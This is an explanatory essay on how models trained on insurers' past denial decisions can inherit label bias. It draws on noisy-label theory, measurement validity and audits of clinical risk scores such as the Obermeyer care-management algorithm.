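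Leaving out a feature can make a model predict need more accurately. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that this must happen under a certain condition. Roughly, a feature makes predictions of need worse if it helps to predict the recorded label but, given the other features, is either unrelated to actual need or related to it in the opposite direction from the label.

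The group in the example meets this condition, because A and B have the same need. Without any features, the model would give every request a score of 0.40. Adding the group as a feature lowers the model's average squared error against the insurer's decisions from 0.240 to 0.226, but raises its error against whether the requests really failed to qualify from 0.200 to 0.214. An engineer who can check the model only against past decisions would see the improvement and keep the feature.

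Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same effect in health data. They trained two models to predict patients' future medical costs and then checked how well each identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. One model used 150 predictors, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model identified more of these patients no matter how many places the care program had.

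Insurers face a harder choice about whether to drop a feature when it reflects both reviewers' assumptions and patients' needs. A nursing home address may predict denials because reviewers assume that the home can provide enough care, but it may also indicate that the patient is frail. Whether to drop the address depends on how it relates to true need, which the insurer's decisions do not record.

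### When wrong labels leave the ranking intact

Label errors do much less damage when reviewers make them at the same rate in both groups. Suppose reviewers wrongly denied 25% of qualifying requests in each group, instead of 10% in one and 40% in the other. Every score would be too high, but a request with a better chance of qualifying would still score lower than one with a worse chance. An insurer that used the model only to rank requests would rank them correctly.

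In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues study label errors whose probability depends only on the true class. In insurance terms, all qualifying requests have the same chance of a wrongful denial, all others have the same chance of a wrongful approval, and the two chances add up to less than 1. Natarajan and colleagues prove that such errors change the best classifier only by moving its threshold.

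If an insurer knows the two error rates, it can move the threshold back. To deny only requests that are more likely than not to be unjustified, an insurer with no wrongful approvals should set the threshold at 0.55 instead of 0.5 if its wrongful denial rate is 10%, and at 0.70 if the rate is 40%. Natarajan and colleagues corrupted 40% of the labels in an artificial dataset, and their methods still classified more than 88% of cases correctly.

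For ranking, the insurer does not need to know the error rates at all. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove that under this kind of noise, the probability of the recorded label always rises with the probability of the true one. They also show how the noise affects the AUC:

AUC against recorded labels = (1 − *α* − *β*) × true AUC + (*α* + *β*)/2

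Here *α* is the share of recorded denials that were wrongful, and *β* is the share of recorded approvals that were wrongful. The inspector general's re-review suggests *α* is about 0.13 for Medicare Advantage, but nobody has measured *β*. If *β* were zero and the errors were random within each class, a model with a true AUC of 0.90 would score about 0.85 against the insurer's decisions. Every model would look somewhat worse when scored against the recorded labels, but the best model would still rank first.

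In the A and B example, the assumption holds within each group but fails once the model combines them. A request in B that certainly qualifies scores 0.40, the same as a request in A with only a 67% chance of qualifying. If the insurer handles the lowest scores first, a patient in B who certainly qualifies will wait behind a patient in A with a 70% chance. More data will not help, because the model already predicts the insurer's decisions correctly.

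The evidence in the previous section suggests that real denials resemble the combined case. A rule about patients' earlier devices led to the walker denial, and the software error involved a physical therapy provider's taxpayer number. Errors like these depend on the service, the facility or the patient's history, and a model can usually learn the pattern from features such as the service code and provider number.

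Errors that vary from case to case do not always change the ranking. Menon and colleagues proved in 2016 that the ranking stays the same if errors are most common in borderline cases and become rarer as the right answer becomes clearer, and if the difference between the two error rates meets a technical condition. They consider this a reasonable model of human labeling, since people make more mistakes on hard cases. It could describe honest disagreement among reviewers, such as the four-to-three vote at Humana's meeting in June 2020, but not a company rule that leads reviewers to deny clear-cut requests for one service.

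### Where the threshold lies

The threshold matters so much in the A and B example because a small difference in reviewers' behavior can move a whole group across it. When the group is the only feature, B's score is above 0.5 because reviewers wrongly deny 40% of its qualifying requests. If they wrongly denied 37%, B's score would be 0.496, and the insurer would approve every request from both groups. At 38%, the score would be 0.504, and the insurer would deny every request from B.

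A threshold of 0.5 is safe in the special case where reviewers are as likely to wrongly deny a given request if it qualifies as to wrongly approve it if it does not. Menon and colleagues' 2016 paper shows that the recorded and true labels then lead to the same decisions at that threshold, even if the error rate varies between requests, as long as it stays below one half. Suppose reviewers in B also wrongly approved 40% of requests that did not qualify. They would then deny 44% of B's requests (12% that did not qualify and 32% that did), and the model would correctly treat an average request in B as more likely to qualify than not.

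The result does not extend to other thresholds. To find the right cutoff, the insurer would have to know how often reviewers make mistakes on each kind of request. This is a particular problem for automatic approval, because insurers have good reason to require a high predicted chance of approval before they approve a request without looking at it. A prediction that high requires both a strong case and a history of lenient review. In the example, qualifying requests in B could never reach 90%, however clear their records.

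The insurer could have solved the problem there by lowering the threshold. If it had approved every request with a predicted chance of at least 60%, it would have approved all the qualifying requests in both groups and no others. With less informative features, lowering the threshold would also lead the insurer to approve some care that patients do not need.

### Fairness checks that use the same labels

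An insurer that checks whether the model performs equally well for different groups can miss such problems if it treats past decisions as the correct answers. The model with only the group feature is perfectly calibrated to those decisions, since it predicts denial rates of 28% in A and 52% in B, the same as in the archive. But only 20% of requests in each group fail to qualify, so the model's scores overstate the share of unjustified requests by 8 percentage points in A and 32 in B.

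To an auditor using the same check, the model that makes no mistakes about need would appear to perform much worse for B. Its decisions match 92% of the reviewers' decisions in A but only 68% in B, where it approves 32 of every 52 requests that reviewers denied. Adjusting the model to match the archive equally well in both groups could bring wrongful denials back.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out how much label bias would overturn a finding about fairness. They studied tools that predict reoffending, for which the recorded label is rearrest. In their main analysis, they assume that some white defendants reoffend without being caught and that the labels for Black defendants are correct. They call this implausible but convenient, and show how to relax it. The errors in an insurer's archive could be similarly uneven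 if wrongful denials were concentrated in one group.

COMPAS had passed a common calibration test because Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues found that if 4% of white defendants were uncaught reoffenders, the tool might fail the same test for actual reoffending, depending on which defendants they were. At about 7%, it could fail regardless of who they were. The recorded AUC for white defendants was about 0.69. With 5% uncaught, the true value could be from 0.63 to 0.76, and with 12%, from 0.51 to 0.84. These ranges are wide because the researchers made no assumptions about which defendants were mislabeled.

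Label bias can also make a fair tool look unfair. The team's second score, built from Pennsylvania sentencing records, appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk of reoffending. The score could have been well calibrated if as few as 3% of the white offenders had reoffended without being caught.

Error rates of this size are possible in insurance. By the rough calculation in the previous section, wrongful denials make up about 1% of all labels. If they were all for one service that accounted for a tenth of requests, about 10% of that service's labels would be wrong. Real errors are unlikely to be so concentrated, but the error rate for some patients could still be much higher than the overall 1%.

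## When is a past decision a valid measure, and of what?

An insurer that checks a model against the insurer's past decisions assumes that those decisions measure what it wants to know, which is true for some purposes. Psychologists have studied this kind of assumption since the 1950s because their test scores also stand in for things nobody can observe. Machine-learning researchers have since borrowed the psychologists' theory.

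### Measuring something nobody can observe

A construct is a quantity one wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as anxiety, intelligence or medical need. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is said to measure. The term came from an American Psychological Association committee that met from 1950 to 1954 to decide what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, set out the idea in full in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

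Some tests need no such theory. An employer who uses a block-sorting test to predict job performance can compare the scores with later performance, and need not care what the test measures. This works only if everyone accepts job performance, the criterion, as an adequate definition of what they want to know. When no criterion is adequate, a researcher has to combine many kinds of evidence. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results suggest that the test measures proneness to anxiety, and a researcher can fairly safely reject the idea that it measures academic ambition.

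Expert judgment is not automatically a valid criterion. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. If a test gives a different result, it may be no worse a measure than the psychiatrist's rating. An insurance reviewer's decision is similarly one fallible reading of the patient's file.

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two main ways a measure can fail. It can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, or too broad and pick up something irrelevant. For example, a history exam with difficult wording gives poor readers low scores even if they know the history. Similarly, in the denied chest CT described earlier, the provider's slow reply counted against the patient. The label "denied" is also too narrow to measure need, because it does not record how badly or how soon a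 patient needed the service.

Messick also argues that validity is a property of a score's interpretation, not of the test itself. The same column of denials can therefore be valid under one interpretation and invalid under another.

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas to machine learning. They argue that many harms studied in algorithmic fairness research come from a mismatch between a construct and the data used to measure it, as when arrests are used to measure crime. They describe seven aspects of validity, along with reliability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) used their framework to examine language models that grade other models' output.

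### One label, three claims

Someone could use the label "denied" to claim any of three things: that this insurer would refuse such a request, that the request failed the coverage rules, or that the patient did not need the care. The table applies Jacobs and Wallach's tests to each claim. It omits hypothesis validity (whether the measurements support interesting hypotheses about the construct), which overlaps with predictive validity.

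| Test | The insurer would refuse | The request failed the coverage rules | The patient did not need the care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: do repeated measurements agree if the construct has not changed? | Good, if the insurer's practice is stable | Poor where the answer depends on the reviewer | Poor where it depends on the reviewer or on company policy |
| Face validity: do the measurements look plausible? | Yes | Usually | Not for denials over paperwork |
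| Content validity: does the label cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Yes, if "denied" has one consistent definition | Mostly, but it includes mistakes and company rules | No. It includes exclusions and missing records, and omits the degree of need |
| Convergent validity: does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Yes, apart from differences in how records define a denial | Fairly well for denials, unknown for approvals | Unknown |
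| Discriminant validity: does it avoid tracking other constructs? | Yes, since anything that sways the insurer is relevant | Doubtful, because company rules and reply times affect it | Doubtful, because coverage limits also affect it |
| Predictive validity: does it predict related facts that played no part in making it? | Yes, such as whether the provider goes unpaid | Poorly, for denials that someone appeals | Largely untested |
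| Consequential validity: what happens when people use it? | A false alarm costs a billing office some time | The insurer may repeat old misreadings of the rules | Patients may go without care they need |

A hospital that wants to forecast denials can therefore use an archive that would be unsuitable for an insurer's model of medical necessity. If the hospital wants to forecast whether it will eventually be paid, though, its labels must include the results of appeals.

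Even a good forecast can go out of date. A model that had learned UnitedHealthcare's 2020 denial rate for post-acute care would have predicted fewer than half of the 2022 denials. The labels would still have been correct in both years, because the company's behavior had changed. As a measure of patients' need, the same labels look unreliable, since Senate investigators found no matching fall in need. Jacobs and Wallach point out that measurements can change either because the method is unstable or because the construct being measured has changed.

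Appeals are one test of whether denials followed the coverage rules, because most denials that did should be upheld. The inspector general's 2026 report found that insurers reversed nearly all appealed nursing-facility denials. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because patients and providers appealed few of these denials, probably chose their strongest cases, and may sometimes have sent new information.

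Agreement between models is weaker evidence of validity than it seems. COMPAS would probably agree with other tools that rely on arrests, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement can give a false sense of security. Two insurers' models might agree closely because the same contractor decided both companies' requests.

Jacobs and Wallach also distinguish predictive validity from the usual test in machine learning, which checks a model on cases held back from training. Accuracy on held-back denials shows that the model has learned the insurer's pattern of denials. To test whether the label measures need, an insurer would have to compare it with something else that need should affect, such as whether patients recover as well without the service.

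The last row of the table is more contentious. Jacobs and Wallach treat consequential validity as one of their seven aspects, and argue that people should not use a measurement if its consequences would compromise values they want to uphold. Messick, whose work they draw on, objects to treating it as a separate type of validity. In his view, a harmful result counts against a measurement only if it comes from a flaw in the measurement. For example, Medicare's 100-day limit on nursing-facility coverage may hurt a patient who would benefit from a longer stay. But a label that records the refusal to cover more days as correct under the coverage rules is accurate, so any objection should be to the limit.

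### Putting a number on validity

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that a numerical estimate of validity would be the share of variation in the scores that is due to the construct. They thought it would rarely be possible to calculate one. It is possible in the invented example of groups A and B, where 20% of requests in each group fail to qualify and reviewers deny 28% of A and 52% of B. The share is the squared correlation between "denied" and "does not qualify". For group A:

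*r*² = (0.20 − 0.28 × 0.20)² / (0.28 × 0.72 × 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 0.64

In group B it is only 0.23. The label therefore measures qualification fairly well for one group and poorly for the other, although both groups have the same need and the same reviewers.

How well a real insurer's past decisions measure whether requests qualified for coverage depends heavily on the share of approvals that were wrong, which nobody has measured. Suppose an insurer denies 7.4% of requests, and 13% of those denials are wrong under Medicare's rules. If every approval is correct, about 86% of the variation in the labels reflects whether requests qualified. If 5% of approvals are also wrong, the figure falls to 47%, because approvals greatly outnumber denials. These figures concern Medicare's coverage rules, and a similar estimate for patients' need would require an independent measure of that need.

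Poor labels do not always make a measure invalid. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first judged temperature by touch, then found that a column of mercury agreed roughly with touch and was far more consistent. Eventually they trusted the thermometer over touch. Similarly, psychologists first valued the Binet intelligence scale because it agreed with teachers' judgments, and later trusted it even when teachers disagreed.

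A model trained on denials might also be better than the reviewers it learned from, and the thermometer example in the previous section showed that this can happen. But scientists had other reasons to trust the thermometer, such as the consistent melting points it gave for samples of the same material. An insurer would need comparable outside evidence before trusting the model over its reviewers, because agreement with their past decisions can't show that the model is better.

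### How often do reviewers agree?

If two reviewers would give different answers to the same request, at most one of those answers can be a correct measure of need. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which people agree when they judge the same cases. Jacobs and Wallach leave it out of their framework because they consider it less relevant to quantitative measurement. It matters more for decision labels, which often come from one person's judgment.

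There is little public evidence on how often insurers' reviewers agree with each other. At the first of the two Humana meetings, in May 2020, reviewers split six to one over a sample case, so two reviewers picked at random would have agreed 71% of the time (15 of 21 possible pairs). At the second, in June, they split four to three, which gives 43% (9 of 21), the lowest rate possible with seven people. Humana used these cases for discussion, so they were probably harder than average, and reviewers likely agree much more often on routine requests.

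The inspector general found that outside experts applying Medicare's rules agreed with 87% of insurers' denials. That figure covers only denials, and it does not measure how often reviewers at the same company agree with one another.

A high rate of agreement can also be misleading when denials are rare. If two reviewers each denied 7.4% of requests completely at random, they would still agree on 86% of them, mostly because both would approve. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

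κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Two reviewers with these denial rates who agreed on 95% of requests would have a kappa of about 0.64.

Training reviewers can raise agreement among them without making their decisions more accurate. At Humana's sessions in late 2021, more than 120 reviewers learned that the correct answer to a sample case was a denial. If they all applied the lesson the same way, their labels would become more consistent, but the labels would measure need better only if the lesson was right.

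### Accurate labels for the wrong question

Better labels may not be enough. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a problem that remains even when every label is accurate. In target specification bias, the quantity that decision makers want to predict differs from the one that the labels are meant to record.

Tal's main example comes from the 1990s. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit to the hospital. It predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. But another model, trained on the same data to produce readable rules, learned a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors said this was likely because patients with asthma often went straight to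 intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. The death records were correct, but doctors wanted to know who would be at risk if everyone received the same care. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent asthma patients home.

Tal distinguishes this problem from two others. A clerk might enter "denied" for a nursing-facility stay that the insurer approved, which is a recording error. Or the insurer might wrongly deny the stay, so that the label misrepresents whether the patient needed it. Tal uses the term "label bias" only for the second problem.

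Even if independent physicians corrected both kinds of error, they would still judge patients in their actual circumstances. A patient whose daughter can help at home may need the facility less than a similar patient who lives alone. If families in one area often provide such help, a model could learn that patients from that area need less care, and apply this to someone there who has no family. An insurer that wants to compare patients as if they all had the same help at home would need a different target, though it might reasonably decide to take family help into account instead. Tal argues that people have to state which conditions they want to hold equal, because they cannot determine this from the data.

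More data from the same source would not reveal the problem, since the new records would show the same pattern of treatment. Tal suggests learning from physicists who build atomic clocks. They estimate how far each clock, even the best, departs from the ideal definition of a second, and include the uncertainty when they use it to calibrate others. An insurer could report how accurately its model predicts need, with a margin of error, instead of how often it matches past decisions. Tal acknowledges that methods for doing this in machine learning are still at an early stage.

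Tal argues that the labels are different from the thing people want to predict, and that people confuse the two when they object that machine learning is only supposed to find patterns in the real world and should not be faulted for failing to predict an imaginary one. The objection is stronger for a hospital's denial forecaster, which is meant to predict what the payer will do. Even then, billing staff may want to know whether the payer would still refuse a claim after they added a missing document, and past decisions alone may not show this.

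### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), Mullainathan and Obermeyer warned that health data measure both a model's inputs and its outcomes imperfectly, so models can reproduce and even magnify existing errors. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), they argue that models trained on badly measured proxies can reproduce racial bias on a larger scale, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. An insurer's model would be trained to predict past denials (A) in the hope of identifying a lack of medical need (B).

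Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note that social scientists have often given little attention to errors in outcomes, perhaps because they assume the errors are random.

Tal argues that a better label can solve the problem when what the label records and what it is meant to measure are different kinds of thing, such as the cost of care and the severity of illness. A better label cannot fully solve the problem when they are the same kind of thing under different conditions, such as the pneumonia patients' actual deaths and the deaths that would have occurred under equal care.

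*Diagnosing Physician Error*, the slides from a talk on medical AI, recommends avoiding human judgment as a label where possible. A model trained on doctors' opinions learns to automate them, including the mistakes. For predicting heart attacks, the slides propose training a model on whether a test found blocked coronary arteries, then comparing its predictions with what happened to patients. They call the test result a good but imperfect proxy. Whether an insurer could do something similar for medical necessity depends on what medical necessity is.

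### Is medical necessity a fact or a standard?

On one view, medical necessity is mainly a fact about the patient. A hip-fracture patient either would or would not recover better in a nursing facility than at home. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, but good studies and careful clinicians can estimate the difference. On this view, a denial is wrong if the patient would have benefited enough from the service, regardless of the insurer's policy.

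The other view is that medical necessity is a standard set by law, contracts and coverage policies. US law generally bars Medicare from paying for care that is not "reasonable and necessary" to diagnose or treat an illness or injury, and no scan or blood test can show whether care is reasonable. Even if a model correctly predicted that two weeks in a facility would let a patient walk 50 meters farther, someone would still have to decide whether that benefit is large enough for the insurer to pay.

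*Judging facts, judging norms* addresses this gap in other fields. Courts use predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend to help decide bail, but that decision also depends on what the court considers acceptable. The paper distinguishes a model that predicts factual evidence from one that predicts how people would judge that evidence. If medical necessity is partly a standard, replacing every human judgment with a patient outcome would leave out how people apply that standard, which the insurer needs to know.

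An insurer's decision does not define medical necessity. If it did, a denial could be wrong only through a clerical error, and Medicare's five levels of appeal would have nothing else to correct. Past decisions also reflect more than the official standard. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe institutional decisions as a mixture of policy, priority categories and human discretion. They cite research on housing vouchers in which the priority categories reflected a loose mix of values, including local ties, health needs and old ideas about who deserves help.

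Medical necessity seems best understood as a standard that reviewers can apply only with facts about what would help the patient. The inspector general's re-review worked in roughly this way, relying on both physicians and coverage experts.

People who disagree about the standard may never agree on whether a label is valid. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists who use "aggressiveness" differently. One means open attacks, while the other includes hidden hostility, so evidence that convinces one that a test works may convince the other that it does not. A physician who takes "necessary" to mean "likely to help this patient" and an insurer that takes it to mean "meets our criteria" could disagree about a denial in the same way. Jacobs and Wallach think measurement is still possible despite such disputes, but they want developers to state which meaning they have chosen. Tal adds that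 patients, physicians and insurers may each define the target differently, and calls for consulting them when they do.

A label can therefore be wrong in several senses. The insurer that refused the Botox treatment already had the records it asked for, so the denial was a mistake even by the insurer's own requirements. The walker denial followed the company's rule about similar devices, but Medicare's coverage rules would have allowed the walker. The refusal to pay for a 101st day in a nursing facility is a wrong label only if the label is meant to record what would help the patient.

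A denial from before the 2024 change in coverage rules might have been defensible at the time but still be the wrong training example for a model that sorts requests in 2026.

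## How much bias have substitute labels caused in clinical risk scores?

The best measurements of the bias a proxy label can cause come from clinical risk scores, which hospitals and insurers use to estimate how ill patients will become or how much care they will need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that a widely used score favored White patients over sicker Black patients because its developer had trained it to predict spending. Researchers have since reanalyzed that case and audited other scores, some of which had little bias or bias with a different cause.

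### The care-management score

Many health systems run care-management programs for patients with complex needs. Nurses coordinate their care, and the program sets aside extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who gets them. By industry estimates, such software was applied to about 200 million people a year in the United States.

Obermeyer and colleagues had access, rare for outside researchers, to a commercial score, its inputs, its training label and the later medical records of the patients it ranked. They studied 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All had insurance, most of them commercial and the rest Medicare. Each year the software calculated a score from the previous year's insurance claims, including the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs,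 but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th percentile.

The score was supposed to identify patients with complex health needs. Its training label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. That count depends partly on which illnesses doctors had diagnosed, so the team also compared test results. Among patients with the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Judging by earlier clinical research, differences of this size correspond to 7.6% and 30% differences in mortality, respectively.

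The team then simulated a program without this gap. Whenever a White patient just above the cutoff was healthier than a Black patient just below it, they gave the place to the Black patient, and they continued until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The top 3% of the sample contains about 3,000 patient-years (one patient's data for one year), so the number belonging to Black patients would rise from about 530 to about 1,400.

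The simulation that produced the 46.5% used patients' actual illnesses during the year, which no one can know in advance. People often quote the figure as if a better model had achieved it, but the models the team trained on other labels, described below, produced smaller changes.

### How the score could be right about cost and wrong about illness

The score passes a fairness check that uses its own label, cost, because Black patients cost about as much as White patients with the same score, or slightly more. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

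The bias arose because Black patients cost less than similarly sick White patients. The average difference was $1,801 per year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 among those with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialist visits, and higher costs for emergency care and dialysis.

Average spending would not have revealed any of this. Black patients cost more overall, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were considerably sicker.

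A simplified example shows why even a model that predicts cost correctly makes this error. Suppose White patients cost $2,500 a year for each chronic condition, and Black patients with the same number of conditions cost $1,800 less in total. A correct prediction of $10,000 then corresponds to 4 conditions for a White patient and about 4.7 for a Black patient. A hospital that ranks patients by predicted cost will treat the two as equally needy.

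### The same patients with three different labels

The comparison so far shows a gap but does not prove that the label caused it. To test this, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, leaving out race and changing only the label. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. Each was trained on two-thirds of the data and tested on the rest.

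The table describes the patients whom each model ranked in the top 3%.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients' share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified expensive and sick patients reasonably well. Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions made almost no difference to the share of avoidable costs in the top group, but it nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Since only the label changed, it must account for the difference. The experiment doesn't show that patients' health would have improved, because nobody ran the program with the new models.

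The new total-cost model selected fewer Black patients than the commercial score did (14.1% against 17.7%). The developer had trained the commercial score on national data, so the fairest comparison is among the three new models.

Doctors decided whether to enroll most of the patients whom the software referred, but they corrected little of the bias, if any. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Had the hospital chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised it to 26.9%. Eligibility rules also affected enrollment, so these results only partly reflect doctors' judgment, but they suggest that insurers cannot assume a human reviewer will undo a biased ranking.

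### Was cost a reasonable target?

One objection is that these programs exist partly to save money, so the score should predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that choosing cost was reasonable. It was also standard in the industry. The Society of Actuaries, for example, judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) separates developers who use cost to estimate need from those who want to find expensive patients to reduce spending, and cost is a proxy only for the first group.

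Cost was also a practical label. Obermeyer told Scientific American, for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019), that it sums up a patient's needs efficiently and is available in many datasets without any cleaning. Eight large insurers declined to comment on the findings for that article.

However, total cost is a questionable target even for a program whose only goal is to save money. Care management saves money mainly by preventing crises that put patients in the hospital, and it increases some other spending, such as on primary care. The best candidates for savings are therefore patients with high avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable costs found more of these patients than the total-cost model did, and it selected one and a half times as many Black patients. Avoidable cost was both the better financial target and the less biased one in this case, though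 that may not be true elsewhere.

A second objection is that the racial gap comes from unequal access to care rather than from the algorithm. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues that a technical explanation of the score would show that cost matters but not that Black patients' costs are low partly because of long-standing inequality in the health system. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the low costs. Poorer patients may have trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, even with insurance. Trust and doctors' attitudes may also matter. In one randomized trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when they saw a Black doctor.

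Unequal access to care probably explains why cost understates Black patients' illness. But access was the same for all three models in the experiment, and the share of Black patients still ranged from 14.1% to 26.7%. The developer's choice of label determined how much of the existing inequality entered the ranking. A better label would not fix unequal access itself, so some patients would still struggle to reach a clinic.

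### What the manufacturer did

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company that made the algorithm, which repeated their analysis on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. Among patients with equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. This is strong confirmation, since the sample was far larger than one hospital's and the company had no obvious reason to want this answer.

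The researchers and the company tried a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, with the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement was to be expected, because the team measured bias by health and the new label included it. Still, the result shows that a developer can remove most of this kind of bias without rebuilding the model. The researchers were working unpaid with the company to develop a better predictor for a future version of the product.

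### Other cases

For knee pain, the old standard was an expert's judgment, as it is for an insurer's decisions. In the United States, Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than other patients whose X-rays radiologists grade as equally severe. The usual grading scale dates from decades-old research on white British populations, and it might miss some physical causes of pain in other groups. Many researchers had instead inferred that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress.

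In 2021 a team that included Obermeyer and Mullainathan tested this by training a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays, using each patient's reported pain as the label instead of the radiologist's grade. They tested the network on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's scores reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

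Pain can have many causes, but the network could predict it only from what the X-rays showed. The network probably did not rely on detecting patients' race from the images, because the team found that its scores still predicted pain among patients of the same race.

The study doesn't show that the change of label caused the whole improvement, though. The main comparison was between a neural network and human graders, so the method of reading the X-rays changed along with the label. The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. Networks trained on diverse samples explained about 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grades did, compared with about 2.3 times for networks trained on equally large samples without any Black patients.

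Using the network instead of radiologists to judge damage could double the share of Black patients' knees that qualify for replacement surgery, from 11% to 22%, under a simulated rule that required severe pain and severe damage on the X-ray. The researchers called this analysis speculative because they had no data on how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would benefit. Both measures also predicted individual pain poorly. The network explained about 16% of the variation in pain between knees, and the radiologists' grades explained about 10%.

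A model trained to predict diabetes diagnoses can underestimate patients' risk of having the disease. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that used age, race or ethnicity and body mass index to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a person with diabetes. When the researchers checked its scores against a fuller label that also included blood tests, they found that it had underestimated the risk for every group, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The training data had labeled people with undiagnosed diabetes as healthy. Missing information about race or ethnicity cannot explain the error, because the model already used it.

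At the University of Chicago, the label was accurate but directed help to the wrong people. Nordling's Nature article *A fairer way forward for AI in health care* reports that data scientists there began in late 2017 to predict how long patients would stay in the hospital, using three years of records. They wanted to find patients who could leave soon, so that the hospital could remove any obstacles to their discharge. Adding zip codes to the clinical data made the predictions more accurate.

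The zip codes linked to longer stays were in poor, mostly African American neighborhoods. Marshall Chin, a physician who worked on the project, explains in UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal* that the hospital would have assigned extra case managers to richer, whiter patients because the model predicted they would leave early. The data team noticed this and began working with the hospital's diversity and equity committee on formal checks for later projects.

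The model was meant to predict length of stay, which was recorded correctly. The mistake was to assume that the patients expected to leave earliest were those who most needed a case manager. The team never found out why patients from poorer areas stayed longer. Those patients may have been sicker on arrival, or less likely to receive the drugs they needed. The case shows how such a bias can arise, but its size can't be estimated without a second label or a measured difference in outcomes.

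### Do the inputs matter as well?

The Chicago team discovered its problem through an input, the zip code, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues blamed the label. In their later *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), Obermeyer's team advised developers to focus on what a model predicts. They wrote that a model with a biased target will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include".

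That is right about whether bias exists, but inputs can affect how much there is, as the cost-prediction experiment described earlier showed. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues ran that experiment on data from the 2019 study. They conclude that when only a proxy label is available, leaving out some predictors can make a risk score more equitable and more accurate. A developer who cannot get a better label can therefore try removing predictors, though the gains are likely to be smaller than those from changing the label.

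### What later audits have found

Much of the later work reuses the 2019 data. The hospital's records are confidential, so Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic version, in which artificial patients follow the statistical patterns of the real ones. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared the same three labels using a new auditing method, AEquity. The method needed only 1,024 patients, balanced by race, to identify the label that produced the least bias, so a developer could run this check before collecting a large dataset.

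In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the errors. They converted the synthetic patients' cost scores into predictions of chronic illness. They trained a random forest on one part of the data to predict illness and used it to sort patients into "pockets" with similar relevant features. They then used a separate part of the data to measure the score's average error in each pocket.

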